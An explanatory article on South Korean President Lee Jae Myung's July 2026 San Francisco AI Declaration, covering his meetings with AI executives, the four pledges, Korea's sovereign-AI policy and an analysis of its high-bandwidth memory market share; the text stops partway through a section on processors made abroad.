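# President Lee Jae Myung's "San Francisco AI Declaration" speech, July 2026

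## What was the San Francisco AI Declaration, and where was it given?

The San Francisco AI Declaration is a speech that South Korean President Lee Jae Myung gave to technology executives, investors and researchers in San Francisco on 24 July 2026. Lee promised that South Korea would become an irreplaceable part of the AI supply chain, which is everything needed to build and run AI, from chips and chip-making equipment to data centres, power, data and skilled people. Lee also promised that the country would put AI to use faster than any other, help other countries build AI markets, and spread the technology's benefits. The presidential office, Cheong Wa Dae, posted the English text the same day under the title *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The declaration is one government's statement of intent, and no other government or company signed it.

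### The visit and the summit

Lee, of the Democratic Party, took office in June 2025. San Francisco was the first stop of an 11-day trip, from 24 July to 3 August, that continued to Brazil, Chile and Argentina. The Korea Times' *Lee to embark on trip to San Francisco, 3 S. American countries* (2026) described the later stops as Lee's first visit to South America as president. Two days before the speech, the presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, told reporters in Seoul that the San Francisco stop was meant to connect the very large domestic AI investments South Korea had announced in June with foreign technology and capital, according to 문's (2026) iNews24 report, *李, 美서 샘 올트먼·젠슨 황 만난다…'샌프란시스코 AI 선언' 발표*.

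On arrival, Lee met four American chief executives one after another at a hotel. According to Choi (2026), in *President Lee Jae Myung conducts sales diplomacy in the U.S.*, he met Dario Amodei of Anthropic first, then Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Hock Tan of Broadcom. Anthropic and OpenAI develop AI models. Nvidia designs the processors that run most of them, and Broadcom designs custom AI chips and networking equipment.

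Lee asked Amodei for Anthropic's "special attention, investment and contributions", in the wording of The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs, calls for greater roles* (2026). Amodei spoke of working with South Korea on data centres and AI security. He also pressed Lee for help in getting government approvals for data centres quickly, and Lee answered, "Speed is one thing I'm known for." Kim described that exchange in the briefing on which The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee's three flagship megaprojects into global investment* is based.

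Lee asked Altman how a society should distribute wealth in the AI era, and Altman replied that giving the public a share in corporate gains might work better than simple cash support. Lee told Huang that deliveries of the processors Nvidia had promised South Korea in 2025 were going smoothly. Huang announced plans to work with five Korean business groups and to set up a joint research institute with KAIST, a leading Korean science university. Tan said that competitiveness in AI depended on long-term investment in memory chips, data centres and talent. Choi's accounts of Altman's and Tan's remarks come from Lee's spokesperson, Kang Yoo-jung, so they are the host's version of private conversations.

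Later that day, Lee hosted the San Francisco AI Summit at the Midway, a cultural complex in the city. The Korea Herald reported that while he spoke from the podium, the four American executives sat onstage with the heads of South Korea's largest technology and industrial groups: Lee Jae-yong of Samsung Electronics, Chey Tae-won of SK Group (the parent of the chipmaker SK hynix), Chung Euisun of Hyundai Motor Group and Lee Hae-jin of the internet company Naver.

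Published attendance figures differ. *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, gave about 150 people, citing South Korean officials. The government's news service reported over 230 in *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026), and Kim said about 230 at a briefing after the event. Officials had forecast "150 or so" at the briefing on 22 July, so Reuters was probably using the planning figure. The higher number is likely closer to the truth, though it also comes from the organisers.

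Korean and American companies announced $950 billion of planned chip deals at the same event, separately from the speech. That evening Lee had dinner at a nearby restaurant with Huang, Tan, the Microsoft executive Rani Borkar and the Korean business leaders. According to Kim, Lee raised a glass and called out "We are—", and the guests answered "Family".

### Memory chips, and why the speech rests on them

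Before the trip, a senior official in the presidential office told reporters, including 문, that the worldwide AI revolution depends on memory chips. The official said South Korea would use the declaration to promise to supply memory and AI chips whatever happened. In the speech, Lee mentions high-bandwidth memory without explaining it.

A computer's processor does the arithmetic, and its memory chips hold the numbers. The usual working memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as an electric charge and loses its contents when the power goes off. Flash memory, the other common type, keeps its contents without power and is used for storage. Samsung and SK hynix make both.

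AI needs a lot of fast working memory. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and the processor has to read all or many of them to produce each new piece of text. If they arrive too slowly, an expensive processor sits idle. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers stack DRAM chips, run thousands of vertical connections through the stack, and mount it beside the processor, which gives the data a shorter and wider path.

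Most of the gain comes from the width of the path:

- An ordinary memory module of the DDR5 type passes 64 bits at a time. At 6.4 billion transfers a second, that is about 51 gigabytes a second.
- A stack of HBM4, a recent generation, passes 2,048 bits at a time. At 8 billion transfers a second, that is about 2,000 gigabytes a second, or 40 times as much.

If a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes, the ordinary module would need about two seconds to deliver them once, while a processor with eight HBM4 stacks could read them about 160 times per second. Real systems serve many users with each read, so a single user would not notice these speeds. A shortage of HBM therefore limits how many AI processors anyone can use, however many the factories make. Two Korean companies produce most of the world's HBM.

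### The speech, in order

Lee opened by comparing San Francisco, which rebuilt after the 1906 earthquake and became a centre of technology, to South Korea, which was one of the poorest countries in the world after the Korean War and became an information technology power. He cited two companies as examples of a similar rise. Samsung entered the semiconductor industry late and came to lead the memory market, and SK hynix took first place in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and had recently listed its shares on the Nasdaq.

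Lee then cited two figures. The first was the June investment plan of about 4,700 trillion won. The second, "over 20 quadrillion won" (roughly $14 trillion), is the combined value of the companies behind the investment initiative he announced that day, not the amount they intend to spend.

Lee's central argument was that better algorithms are no longer enough to compete in AI, and that countries and companies now also compete on computing power, stable energy, data, and how quickly they put AI to work in industry and daily life. He said that AI models and chips depend on each other, because the best model cannot run without a steady supply of advanced chips, and the best chip creates new value only if people want AI. In his view, technology, factories, data, energy, markets and talent form one vast supply chain, and everyone in it shares the task of keeping it resilient.

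This account of the competition suits South Korea, which is much stronger in chips and manufacturing than in the most advanced AI models. Lee's guests seem to have noticed the gap. Kim reported that Huang and other American executives said over dinner that the country needed to build its own AI model.

Lee then asked three questions. How can the world move beyond making AI more intelligent and apply it quickly enough to create new markets? How can it build an AI market in which all nations take part, not just one? And how can it make sure AI develops around human values and its benefits reach people fairly? He said fierce competition alone could not settle these questions and that they called for global cooperation.

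Four pledges answer the argument about supply and the three questions:

1. South Korea will become an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain, building on its memory chips and adding production sites outside the Seoul region so that output continues through any crisis.
2. It will use AI faster and more effectively than any other country, offering its factories, cities and logistics centres as a test bed and starting an "AI for All" project for all 50 million citizens toward the end of 2026.
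3. It will serve as a hub that widens the world's AI market, working with other countries and international organisations on AI that fits each country's language, culture and industry.
4. It will help make AI more responsible and human-centred, and look for a new way of distributing the gains, with the aim of an "AI Universal Basic Society" that secures everyone's basic rights, such as education and healthcare.

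Lee ended the speech by saying that South Korea had succeeded so far by catching up with leading nations and now wanted to lead in presenting a vision for AI. He asked the executives in the room to be bridges between countries, as the Golden Gate Bridge had linked San Francisco to the world, and finished with a line about mutual support from the theme song of the sitcom *Friends*.

### What kind of text it is

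The San Francisco AI Declaration is Lee's own statement, unlike the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a common statement about AI risks. The presidential office posted it under Lee's name, with no signatories, among the president's other speeches. It creates no organization and no procedure for checking progress, and the only future date it gives is for the launch of the AI for All project. Lee said the speech would "propose a cooperative global framework", but the text doesn't specify its members or rules.

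The speech is therefore not legally binding. Neither other governments nor the executives who sat onstage agreed to anything through it. South Korea made a political commitment, which voters and investors can hold Lee to but no court could enforce. The AI Framework Act, South Korea's general law on AI, already had legal force before Lee mentioned it in San Francisco. The memorandums that companies signed at the summit are agreements between those companies.

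AsiaOne described the declaration as setting out South Korea's ambitions for technological cooperation with the United States. That description fits the audience, but the text never mentions the US government. Lee thanked the business leaders of both countries and addressed nearly every request to companies.

### Which words belong to which occasion

Lee spoke several times in two days and reused phrases, so it is easy to attribute a quotation to the wrong event. The official English version of the declaration uses "irreplaceable" twice, once for the pillar of the supply chain and once, near the end, for a "global hub for AI cooperation".

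Lee compared AI with fire in his closing remarks at the summit, not in the declaration. The iNews24 reporter 송 (2026) reported in *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령 "韓, 대체 불가 AI 공급망 핵심국가로 도약"* that he called AI a "new fire" that humanity had discovered. The remarks also covered democracy, which the declaration leaves out. Lee argued that a working economy has to be transparent, fair and predictable, and that South Koreans had proved their democratic ability in the turmoil of about two years earlier, a reference to the martial law crisis of December 2024.

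On 25 July Lee had lunch with Korean residents of the San Francisco area and returned to both themes. He called the AI era "a truly new opportunity for Korea", according to The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). He also repeated the fire comparison. He was blunter with this audience than with the executives. He wanted other countries to think that "nothing can be done without Korea", and he said that global industry would not function without two Korean semiconductor plants, as Choi (2026) reported in *President Lee Holds Meeting with Korean Residents in the U.S.* In the declaration, Lee expressed the same idea more courteously, calling South Korea a "steadfast partner" on which others can rely.

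### One Korean sentence, several English ones

The sentence that most newspapers quoted is ambiguous in Korean. Lee said that the country would leap forward to become *daeche bulgahan geullobeol AI gonggeummang-ui haeksim gukga*. Word by word, that is "irreplaceable – global AI supply chain's – core country". Korean grammar allows "irreplaceable" to describe either the supply chain or the country.

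Translations accordingly differ on whether South Korea or the supply chain is irreplaceable. The official text calls South Korea the "irreplaceable pillar". The news agency Yonhap also applies the word to the country, with "an irreplaceable, core nation", in a story The Korea Times ran as *Lee declares vision to make Korea leader in AI supply chain* (2026). The Korea Herald wrote "an indispensable core country". Nguyen's article for the government news service applies "irreplaceable" to Korea in the headline, but in the body it applies the word to the supply chain and describes South Korea as a core nation within it.

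Lee almost certainly meant that the world could not replace South Korea in the AI supply chain. This is a much bolder claim than saying the world needs an AI supply chain, which hardly anyone would dispute. He had spoken of an "irreplaceable Republic of Korea" on 8 June, marking his first anniversary in office, in *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference* (2026). The day after the declaration, he invited American venture capital firms to become partners of an "irreplaceable Korea", in *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Silicon Valley Venture Investment Meetup* (2026).

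The official English version of the fourth pledge differs in meaning from the Korean in two smaller ways. In the English, South Korea enacted its AI Framework Act "last January", but the Korean verb that 송 quotes means the law came into force then. Parliament had passed it earlier. The official translators also added "Universal" to "AI Universal Basic Society". The Korean is *AI gibon sahoe*, which The Korea Herald translated as "AI basic society".

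## What had Lee already said about AI before San Francisco?

Lee had been making three of the four San Francisco pledges in some form since his 2025 election campaign. The other, a promise to supply the world's AI industry with chips, barely appears in his main AI statements of 2025 and seems to date from 2026. The speech leaves out one of his most persistent arguments, that South Korea must build its own AI models.

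| Occasion | What Lee or his government promised | San Francisco pledge it anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Election campaign, April 2025 | 100 trillion won for AI, a place among the top three AI powers, free AI tools for every citizen | Fastest use of AI; hub for other countries; shared benefits |
| Ulsan, June 2025 | An "AI highway" and Korean-built models | AI supply chain, but only the part about data centres |
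| UN, September 2025 | "AI for all" as an international norm | Hub for other countries; shared benefits |
| APEC summit, November 2025 | A regional AI initiative | Hub for other countries |
| National action plan, February 2026 | 326 recommendations to ministries | All four, though supply only in part |
| G7 summit, June 2026 | Partnerships to give poorer countries access to AI | Hub for other countries; shared benefits |

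### The 2025 campaign

Lee set out his AI platform in April 2025 while visiting FuriosaAI, a Korean start-up that designs AI chips. According to Platum's *South Korean Opposition Leader Pledges $75 Billion for AI Development*, he promised to invest 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) in AI, using public money to attract private investment, and to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. He also wanted the country to secure at least 50,000 GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models.

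Lee had already said much of what is in the San Francisco speech. "AI for All" was then a promise of free access to advanced AI tools for every citizen, and the "AI Basic Society" was to protect citizens' lives through AI. Lee proposed an international investment fund and partnerships with Pacific, Indian and Middle Eastern countries, which together would form a base of one billion users. He also used the line about moving from catching up to leading.

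In the platform, Lee cited South Korea's past decision to invest in semiconductors as an example to follow, but his concrete promises were about chips the country needed for itself.

Kwon Sung-dong, floor leader of the People Power Party, compared the plan to a good, cheap meal served without rice. He said AI and chip-making need stable, affordable electricity, and he doubted that Lee would provide it, given his past positions on nuclear power. In San Francisco, Lee listed a stable energy supply among the conditions for competing in AI.

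### Ulsan and the argument over sovereign AI

On 20 June 2025, at his first regional event as president, Lee attended a launch ceremony for an AI data centre in Ulsan, an industrial city in the south-east. He promised to build "the highway of the AI era", his government's term for computing power and data that anyone in the country can use.

At a meeting with companies the same day, the head of a software industry association urged the government to develop "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country builds and controls itself. Lee agreed and criticized people who thought this was a waste of money because ChatGPT already existed. Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025) quotes him as saying that they might as well argue that Koreans should stop farming because Vietnam has plenty of rice.

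This is an argument about dependence, and it can hold even if the foreign product is cheaper and better. A country that gives up farming saves money as long as others keep selling it food, but if they stop, it can't quickly get its fields and farmers back.

The comparison is weaker on quality. Korean rice feeds people as well as Vietnamese rice does, but a Korean model well behind the best foreign ones can only partly replace them. How much that matters depends on the job. A weaker model may be good enough to process a welfare application, but a company using one to defend its network could be in serious trouble if its attackers have a stronger model.

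Lee's appointments reflected the same position. He made Ha Jung-woo, Naver's former AI chief and the country's most vocal advocate of sovereign AI, the first presidential chief AI adviser. He then nominated Bae Kyung-hoon, who had led LG's development of large models, as science minister. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* (2025) called the strategy a risky, state-led bet.

By August 2025 the government had picked five teams to build Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. It planned to help pay for GPUs, data and staff, and to cut the field in stages to two teams in 2027. Renting 1,000 GPUs for one team in the second half of 2025 took 31 billion won of the budget, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

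### From the United Nations to Gyeongju

Lee took "AI for All" abroad in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He warned that countries which passively followed the changes AI brings would face a "dystopia of deepening polarization and inequality". He wanted "AI for all" to become the "new normal" of the international community, and said AI could help solve global problems such as the climate crisis, as Asia Business Daily's *'UN General Assembly Speech' President Lee* reported. The next day he chaired a Security Council debate on AI and called on countries to establish a principle of "responsible use", according to the same newspaper's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*.

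Lee had used the slogan in the campaign as the name of a service for Koreans and at the UN as a principle for all countries. In San Francisco he used both meanings without distinguishing them. The "AI for All" project is the domestic service, while "AI for All, AI for Solving Global Challenges" is the motto of the Global AI Hub, an initiative with international organisations to widen access to AI.

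At the UN, Lee had also promised to present an "APEC AI Initiative" at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit he was to chair in Gyeongju. APEC has 21 member economies, including the United States and China. On 1 November 2025 its leaders adopted the Gyeongju Declaration, committing to use AI and respond to demographic change in ways that support inclusive growth, according to Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch AI for All vision, adopt Gyeongju Declaration* (2025). Lee's promise to act as a hub for other countries therefore had some international backing before San Francisco.

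### The action plan for 2026–2028

For most of 2025 it was hard to tell how the government meant to reach these goals. After a policy committee presented its programme that August, an official at an IT company complained that the government was repeating campaign pledges, such as the 50,000 GPUs, without clearly explaining how it would achieve them (*National Policy Planning Committee's 'AI Action Plan' Falls Short*, Asia Business Daily).

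A more detailed answer came in February 2026, with the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan for 2026–2028. It has three policy pillars:

- **Building an ecosystem for AI innovation**, which covers computing power, new technology, skilled people, models and regulation.
- **Using AI across the whole country**, in industry, public services, the regions, culture and defence.
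- **Contributing to a global AI Basic Society**, through welfare, work and education at home and AI diplomacy abroad.

The committee divided these into 12 fields, 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, and gave ministries a deadline for each recommendation, 266 of them before the end of 2026. This makes the plan more concrete than a list of slogans, though many of the recommendations only require a ministry to draw up a further plan.

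The pledge to use AI faster than anyone else comes largely from the second pillar, which includes South Korea's goal of leading the world in manufacturing by 2030. The committee also set 2030 as the target for ranking first in physical AI, which acts through robots, vehicles and factory machines. The third pillar contains the AI Basic Society and the plan to build on the APEC initiative, including a special district for an Asia-Pacific AI hub.

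The committee's goals match the supply pledge less closely. The committee wanted at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028, but that goal concerns supply within South Korea. It also wanted the country's share of the world market for system semiconductors (chips that process data instead of storing it) to rise from about 3% to at least 10% by 2030. South Korea is weak in this market, and in San Francisco Lee relied instead on the country's strength in memory chips.

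The committee also wrote that South Korea should make the most of its strengths in manufacturing and semiconductors, because the United States and China were so far ahead in technology, capital and market size that a strategy of catching up had reached its limits. Lee praised the same strengths in San Francisco but did not mention the gap.

The government still planned to develop Korean models. In December 2025, Lee asked the science ministry whether its goal was AI that everyone could benefit from or sovereign AI itself, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*. The ministry was then aiming for a model among the world's ten best by the second half of 2026. The action plan combines the two goals by making an independent, world-class Korean model the foundation for "AI for All".

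### The last weeks before the trip

On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models abroad at once, and South Korea got no exemption as an ally, as 심 (2026) reported for the news agency Newsis in *"AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유*. The cutoff was similar to the one in the rice argument, where a supplier stops selling.

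Four days later Lee was at the G7 summit in Evian, France, as a guest. TRT World's *South Korea's Lee highlights AI inequality, pushes for global partnership at G7* (2026) reports that he spoke about how hard it is for developing countries to get advanced AI, and called for closer partnerships between donor and recipient countries and for the benefits of AI to be shared widely. Emma Chanlett-Avery and Juliet Lee (2026) add in the Asia Society Policy Institute's *Asia Policy Brief* that the president stressed stable supply chains in the AI era. That brings the G7 remarks closer to the San Francisco speech than anything he had said at the UN. The investment plan that gave the supply pledge its substance also dates from June.

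Back in Seoul on 16 July, Lee told ministers to plan on the assumption that foreign access to Mythos would be blocked, although Washington had by then partly lifted its controls. He compared the situation to having someone else guard your front gate, who may get annoyed, throw it open and leave. Bae, the science minister, said that each company in the Korean model project was getting 753 Nvidia B200 processors, and that with about 10,000 they could match Mythos. Lee replied that the government should buy GPUs as fast as possible. *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"* (서, 2026) reports the exchange. Bae's estimate looks optimistic because it assumes that the teams mainly lacked processors. His plan would also require buying more American chips to make South Korea less dependent on American models.

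The government was still describing its AI policy in terms of sovereignty in the week of the trip. Kim and Han (2026) report in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* that on 20 July officials presented "AI for All" as a way to reduce reliance on foreign technology companies, with at least 80% of the platform's models being Korean. The next day Kim Yong-beom, Lee's policy chief, described the project on Facebook as a way to secure AI sovereignty, according to 최 (2026) in *靑 김용범 "모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장"*.

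### What changed in San Francisco

Lee had made his earlier promises to voters, ministers and heads of government. In San Francisco he spoke to foreign chief executives whose chips, models and capital he wanted, and he began with what South Korea could supply them. He also described "AI for All" as a source of demand for the whole industry and invited the executives to choose South Korea as their "stage for innovation and investment". He did not mention the planned 80% share for Korean models.

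In the speech, Lee did not mention the 100 trillion won, the 50,000 GPUs or the ambition to be among the top three AI powers. He also did not use the term "sovereign AI" or mention a Korean-built foundation model. The closest passage is the third pledge's offer to help other countries develop AI that suits them.

Lee said on 16 July that South Korea was building sovereign AI to avoid becoming subordinate to the American and Chinese systems, and that one aim of the policy was "horizontal" AI cooperation with other countries, as 서 reported. In the San Francisco speech eight days later, he promised "horizontal partnerships with various nations" but did not mention the concern about subordination.

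Lee did not explain this in the speech. A possible reason, though this is only an inference, is that his audience included Altman and Amodei, who sell the models that sovereign AI is meant to make less necessary. The rice argument would also have fit poorly with the supply pledge, because a foreign company that accepted it would not want to rely on South Korea for memory and would look for a second source. Lee instead asked his guests to trust that South Korea would keep supplying them "under any circumstances".

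The silence did not mark a change of policy. On 18 August, less than four weeks after the speech, the science ministry advanced teams led by Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research in the Korean model project and eliminated Motif Technologies. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) also treats a sovereign Korean model and the San Francisco pledges as parts of one plan.

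The government said the project's new models were narrowing the gap with the world's leading systems (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea advances three teams to final stage of sovereign AI-model project*), but Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) described a widening gap. On an index that combines several AI benchmarks, the best Korean model scored 47 and the leading Claude Opus model scored 63. The project's goal of 95% of frontier performance required a score above 57. The Korean model, made by Motif, was eliminated because it did poorly on usability.

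By then, the ministry was considering whether to concentrate its limited GPUs on one team instead of continuing to spread them among several, with the aim of matching the best foreign models.

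## Can South Korea become irreplaceable in the AI supply chain?

South Korea is already close to irreplaceable in memory chips over periods of about a year. If its factories lost half their HBM output, the only other large maker, Micron of the United States, could probably make up between a sixth and three-fifths of the loss within a year. In his first pledge, Lee went further and promised that production would continue through any crisis, but South Korea depends on machines, processors and fuel from abroad to keep producing.

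### What Lee pledged

Lee said South Korea would be a "trusted manufacturing base for AI semiconductors". The Seoul region and the provinces would share production in a "multi-hub production network". He called this domestic supply chain a "national safeguard" against any crisis and an investment to prevent future global shortages. He also promised an AI hub connecting data centres with physical AI.

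A shutdown at a chip supplier does more damage when buyers have no alternative, but it is no less likely. Spreading factories over several regions protects against local accidents such as a fire, a flood or a failed power line. It offers much less protection against a war on the peninsula, a blockade or a fuel shortage, which would hit every region at once.

### The June investment plan

The pledge is based on the investment plan that Lee presented in Seoul on 29 June with the chairmen of Samsung and SK. The "about 4,700 trillion won" in the speech is roughly the sum of what the two groups announced that day. Financial News' *A staggering 4,700 trillion won* (2026) gives 2,655 trillion for Samsung and 2,100 trillion for SK, a total of about $3.1 trillion. *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae, 2026) puts the government's annual budget at about 728 trillion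 won.

The site figures from Financial News, which largely match those in Argus' *S Korea's Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026), give this division:

| Place | What the companies plan | Trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeongtaek, Yongin and other existing Samsung sites | Samsung chip plants | 2,030 |
| Yongin | Four SK hynix plants, the last by 2033 | 600 |
| The southwest | Four memory plants, two for each company | 800 |
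| Cheongju | SK hynix flash memory plant and HBM packaging | 100 |
| Cheonan and Onyang | Samsung HBM plants | 56 |
| Several regions | SK data centres with a capacity of 15 gigawatts, by 2035 | 1,000 |
| Several regions | Samsung's robots, displays, batteries and other businesses | 169 |
| Total | | 4,755 |

Some published totals are much smaller because they count different things. The consultancy Samil PwC added up the projects on the government's list and got 1,461 trillion won (*Q&A로 보는 '3대 메가프로젝트'*, 2026). The government's news service put the cost at 1,558 trillion won (Theresia, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, 2026). The companies' totals include many of the same projects, so adding them to the government's total would count much of the money twice.

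Nearly all of the money is private. The government promised the chip industry 30 trillion won over 15 years, or 2 trillion a year (Yang, 2026, *South Korea unveils massive tech projects*). Lee also said that 20 trillion won of state support for the merger of Gwangju and South Jeolla province would go to semiconductors (서, 2026, *South Jeolla-Gwangju merger fund of 20 trillion won*). Otherwise the state mainly contributes land, permits, power lines and water. Some of the private money may come from abroad. SK Telecom said it was considering foreign technology companies and overseas capital as funders for its data centres (Reuters).

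Between 22% and 30% of the plan's 4,755 trillion won was public before June. In November 2025 Samsung had announced 450 trillion won of investment in Korea over five years, and estimates for SK's Yongin site had reached about 600 trillion, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Raises Yongin Investments to KRW 600T* (2025). Samsung had also raised the budget for its own Yongin complex from 300 to 360 trillion won in January 2024, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Advanced System Semiconductor Industrial Complex Investment Expanded*. The share is given as a range because Samsung's two figures probably overlap by an unknown amount. The main additions were the southwestern plants, most of the data centres, and ten more years of Samsung spending.

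The plan doesn't bind the companies. Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a stock-exchange filing, describes an "investment vision for 2026–2040", gives no date for a board decision, and warns that the plan could change with the market. It allots 1,650 trillion won to Yongin and the existing chip sites, compared with 2,030 trillion in the public presentation, so even the largest item is uncertain by several hundred trillion. SK hynix will build in the southwest in stages, depending on demand and its board's approval. Neither company said when construction there would start, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, SK chip investment timelines leave room for adjustment*.

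These conditions affect whether Lee can keep his promise to prevent future shortages. Memory is a cyclical business, and in the slump of 2023 both companies lost money on chips and cut output. To prevent the next shortage, they would have to keep building through the next slump, when they have the most reason to stop. The government could pay them to keep building, but 2 trillion won a year is only about 1% of the cost of a single southwestern plant, which is about 200 trillion won.

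### What would count as irreplaceable?

A supplier is irreplaceable if its buyers cannot find an adequate substitute soon enough. A year is a reasonable limit for AI chips, because Nvidia releases a new generation of processors about once a year and a data centre that waits that long for memory loses much of its value.

Korean companies' share of HBM is the best evidence for President Lee's claim. Chanlett-Avery and Lee put it at roughly 90%, which looks somewhat too high for 2026. Counterpoint Research put SK hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). The two Korean companies' combined share was 83%, up from 79% in the first quarter. For 2027, UBS forecasts shares of 41% for Samsung and 39% for SK hynix, measured by storage capacity rather than revenue.

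South Korean companies earn about two-thirds of all DRAM revenue, including HBM. Samsung had 37.8% in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), which uses figures from the research firm TrendForce.

These are the companies' shares, and SK hynix makes a large part of its ordinary DRAM in Wuxi, China, so "two-thirds" overstates what South Korea itself produces. But both companies do most of their HBM work in South Korea. The investment bank Bernstein estimated their HBM sales from the export statistics of the provinces where they make it.

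Each Korean company is easier to replace than South Korea as a whole. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell by 8 percentage points and Micron's fell by 3, while Samsung's rose by 12. Buyers moved a lot of business in three months, but mostly from one Korean company to the other. Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). If that is right, SK hynix lost the "top spot" in the same quarter that Lee praised it for holding that position in his San Francisco speech.

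### The shortage of 2026

Lee spoke at a very good time for memory sellers. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) shows that DRAM revenue rose 59.5% in the second quarter while shipments grew only modestly, so most of the increase came from higher prices. Apple raised Mac and iPad prices and blamed the shortage, according to AP's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026). DRAM revenue rose another 24.5% in the third quarter, to more than $192 billion.

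HBM makes the shortage of ordinary memory worse. It takes three to four times as many wafers (the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips) as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). A company that switches a production line to HBM therefore loses several times as much ordinary memory as it gains in HBM. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027.

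The shortage is weaker evidence for Lee's claim than it appears, because when every factory is full, no supplier can be replaced, including the American company Micron. High prices also help rivals grow. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that in the year to the second quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue rose fivefold at Micron and about eightfold at CXMT, the largest Chinese maker. Much of that growth came from higher prices, but CXMT had reached 7% of world DRAM revenue by then, according to TweakTown's *Samsung leads the DRAM market in 2026 as China's CXMT gains ground*.

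A Counterpoint analyst expected Micron to pass SK hynix in DRAM soon, but SK hynix was still 8 points ahead in the third quarter, according to TrendForce. CXMT looks like a threat mainly in ordinary memory and inside China, since export controls keep it from getting the most advanced chip-making machines and make its chips an awkward choice for American buyers.

Long construction times give South Korea an advantage for a few years. Developing a Korean industrial complex has often taken more than ten years, though the government wants to cut that by more than half. Even the urgent southwestern project has a four-year target. Rivals can move faster where they already have a building with room for more machines, roughly as Micron is doing.

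### A worked example: losing half the output

If an accident or a power failure stopped half of SK hynix's HBM production for a year, the world would lose 25% of its supply, based on second-quarter market shares. How much of that could other producers replace?

Micron made 40,000 to 50,000 HBM wafers a month in 2025 and plans to add up to 60,000 a month by the end of 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다*. The estimate depends on how much of that addition was already running in the second quarter, when Micron had its 18% share:

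- If none of it was, Micron could go from about 45,000 wafers to 105,000. Its output would rise by 133%, which is worth 24% of the original world supply.
- If half of it was, Micron could go from 75,000 to 105,000. Its output would rise by 40%, which is worth about 7%.

Samsung could also help. Bernstein estimates its HBM revenue grew 33% in the third quarter alone. If all of that growth were extra output, it would equal another 11% of world supply, though part of it surely came from higher prices. Micron and Samsung together could therefore replace most, and perhaps all, of SK hynix's lost output within a year.

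An accident that affected the whole country would have a very different result. If both Korean companies lost half their HBM output, the world would lose 41.5% of its supply, and only Micron could respond. Its 7 to 24% would cover between 17% and 58% of the gap. If Korean production stopped completely, Micron could cover at most 29%.

Even these figures overstate how much of SK hynix's output its rivals could replace, because buyers are already counting on the memory from Micron's and Samsung's planned expansions. If that memory replaced SK hynix's output instead, HBM supply would stop growing for a year while demand kept rising. To produce more than planned, the rivals would have to convert ordinary DRAM lines and find more of the machines that bond the chips into stacks. Hanmi Semiconductor, a major maker of those machines, warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027 (Hsiao, 2026,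 *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*). Hanmi is also Korean, so a crisis affecting the whole country could delay Micron's expansion too.

Buyers must also test each new product before they use it. TrendForce reported in June that signal timing problems had delayed customers' approval of SK hynix's HBM4, and the company moved some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime. If this process can delay the market leader by months, it could also delay a rival rushing out extra supply.

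The percentages are rough because the example uses revenue shares to estimate output and treats all wafers as equally productive. Even so, the difference between losing one company's supply and losing all of South Korea's is too large for these simplifications to erase. Lee's claim holds for HBM over one year. It is much less certain over five years, because Micron and others would have time to build new plants.

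### What South Korea cannot replace itself

Lee's phrase "manufacturing base for AI semiconductors" covers processors as well as memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's, and mounts most of the HBM beside them. Samsung also makes processors for other companies, but it is a distant second. *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* (Yi, 2026) reports that a memorandum between Samsung and Broadcom, announced at the summit, covers both this work and memory.

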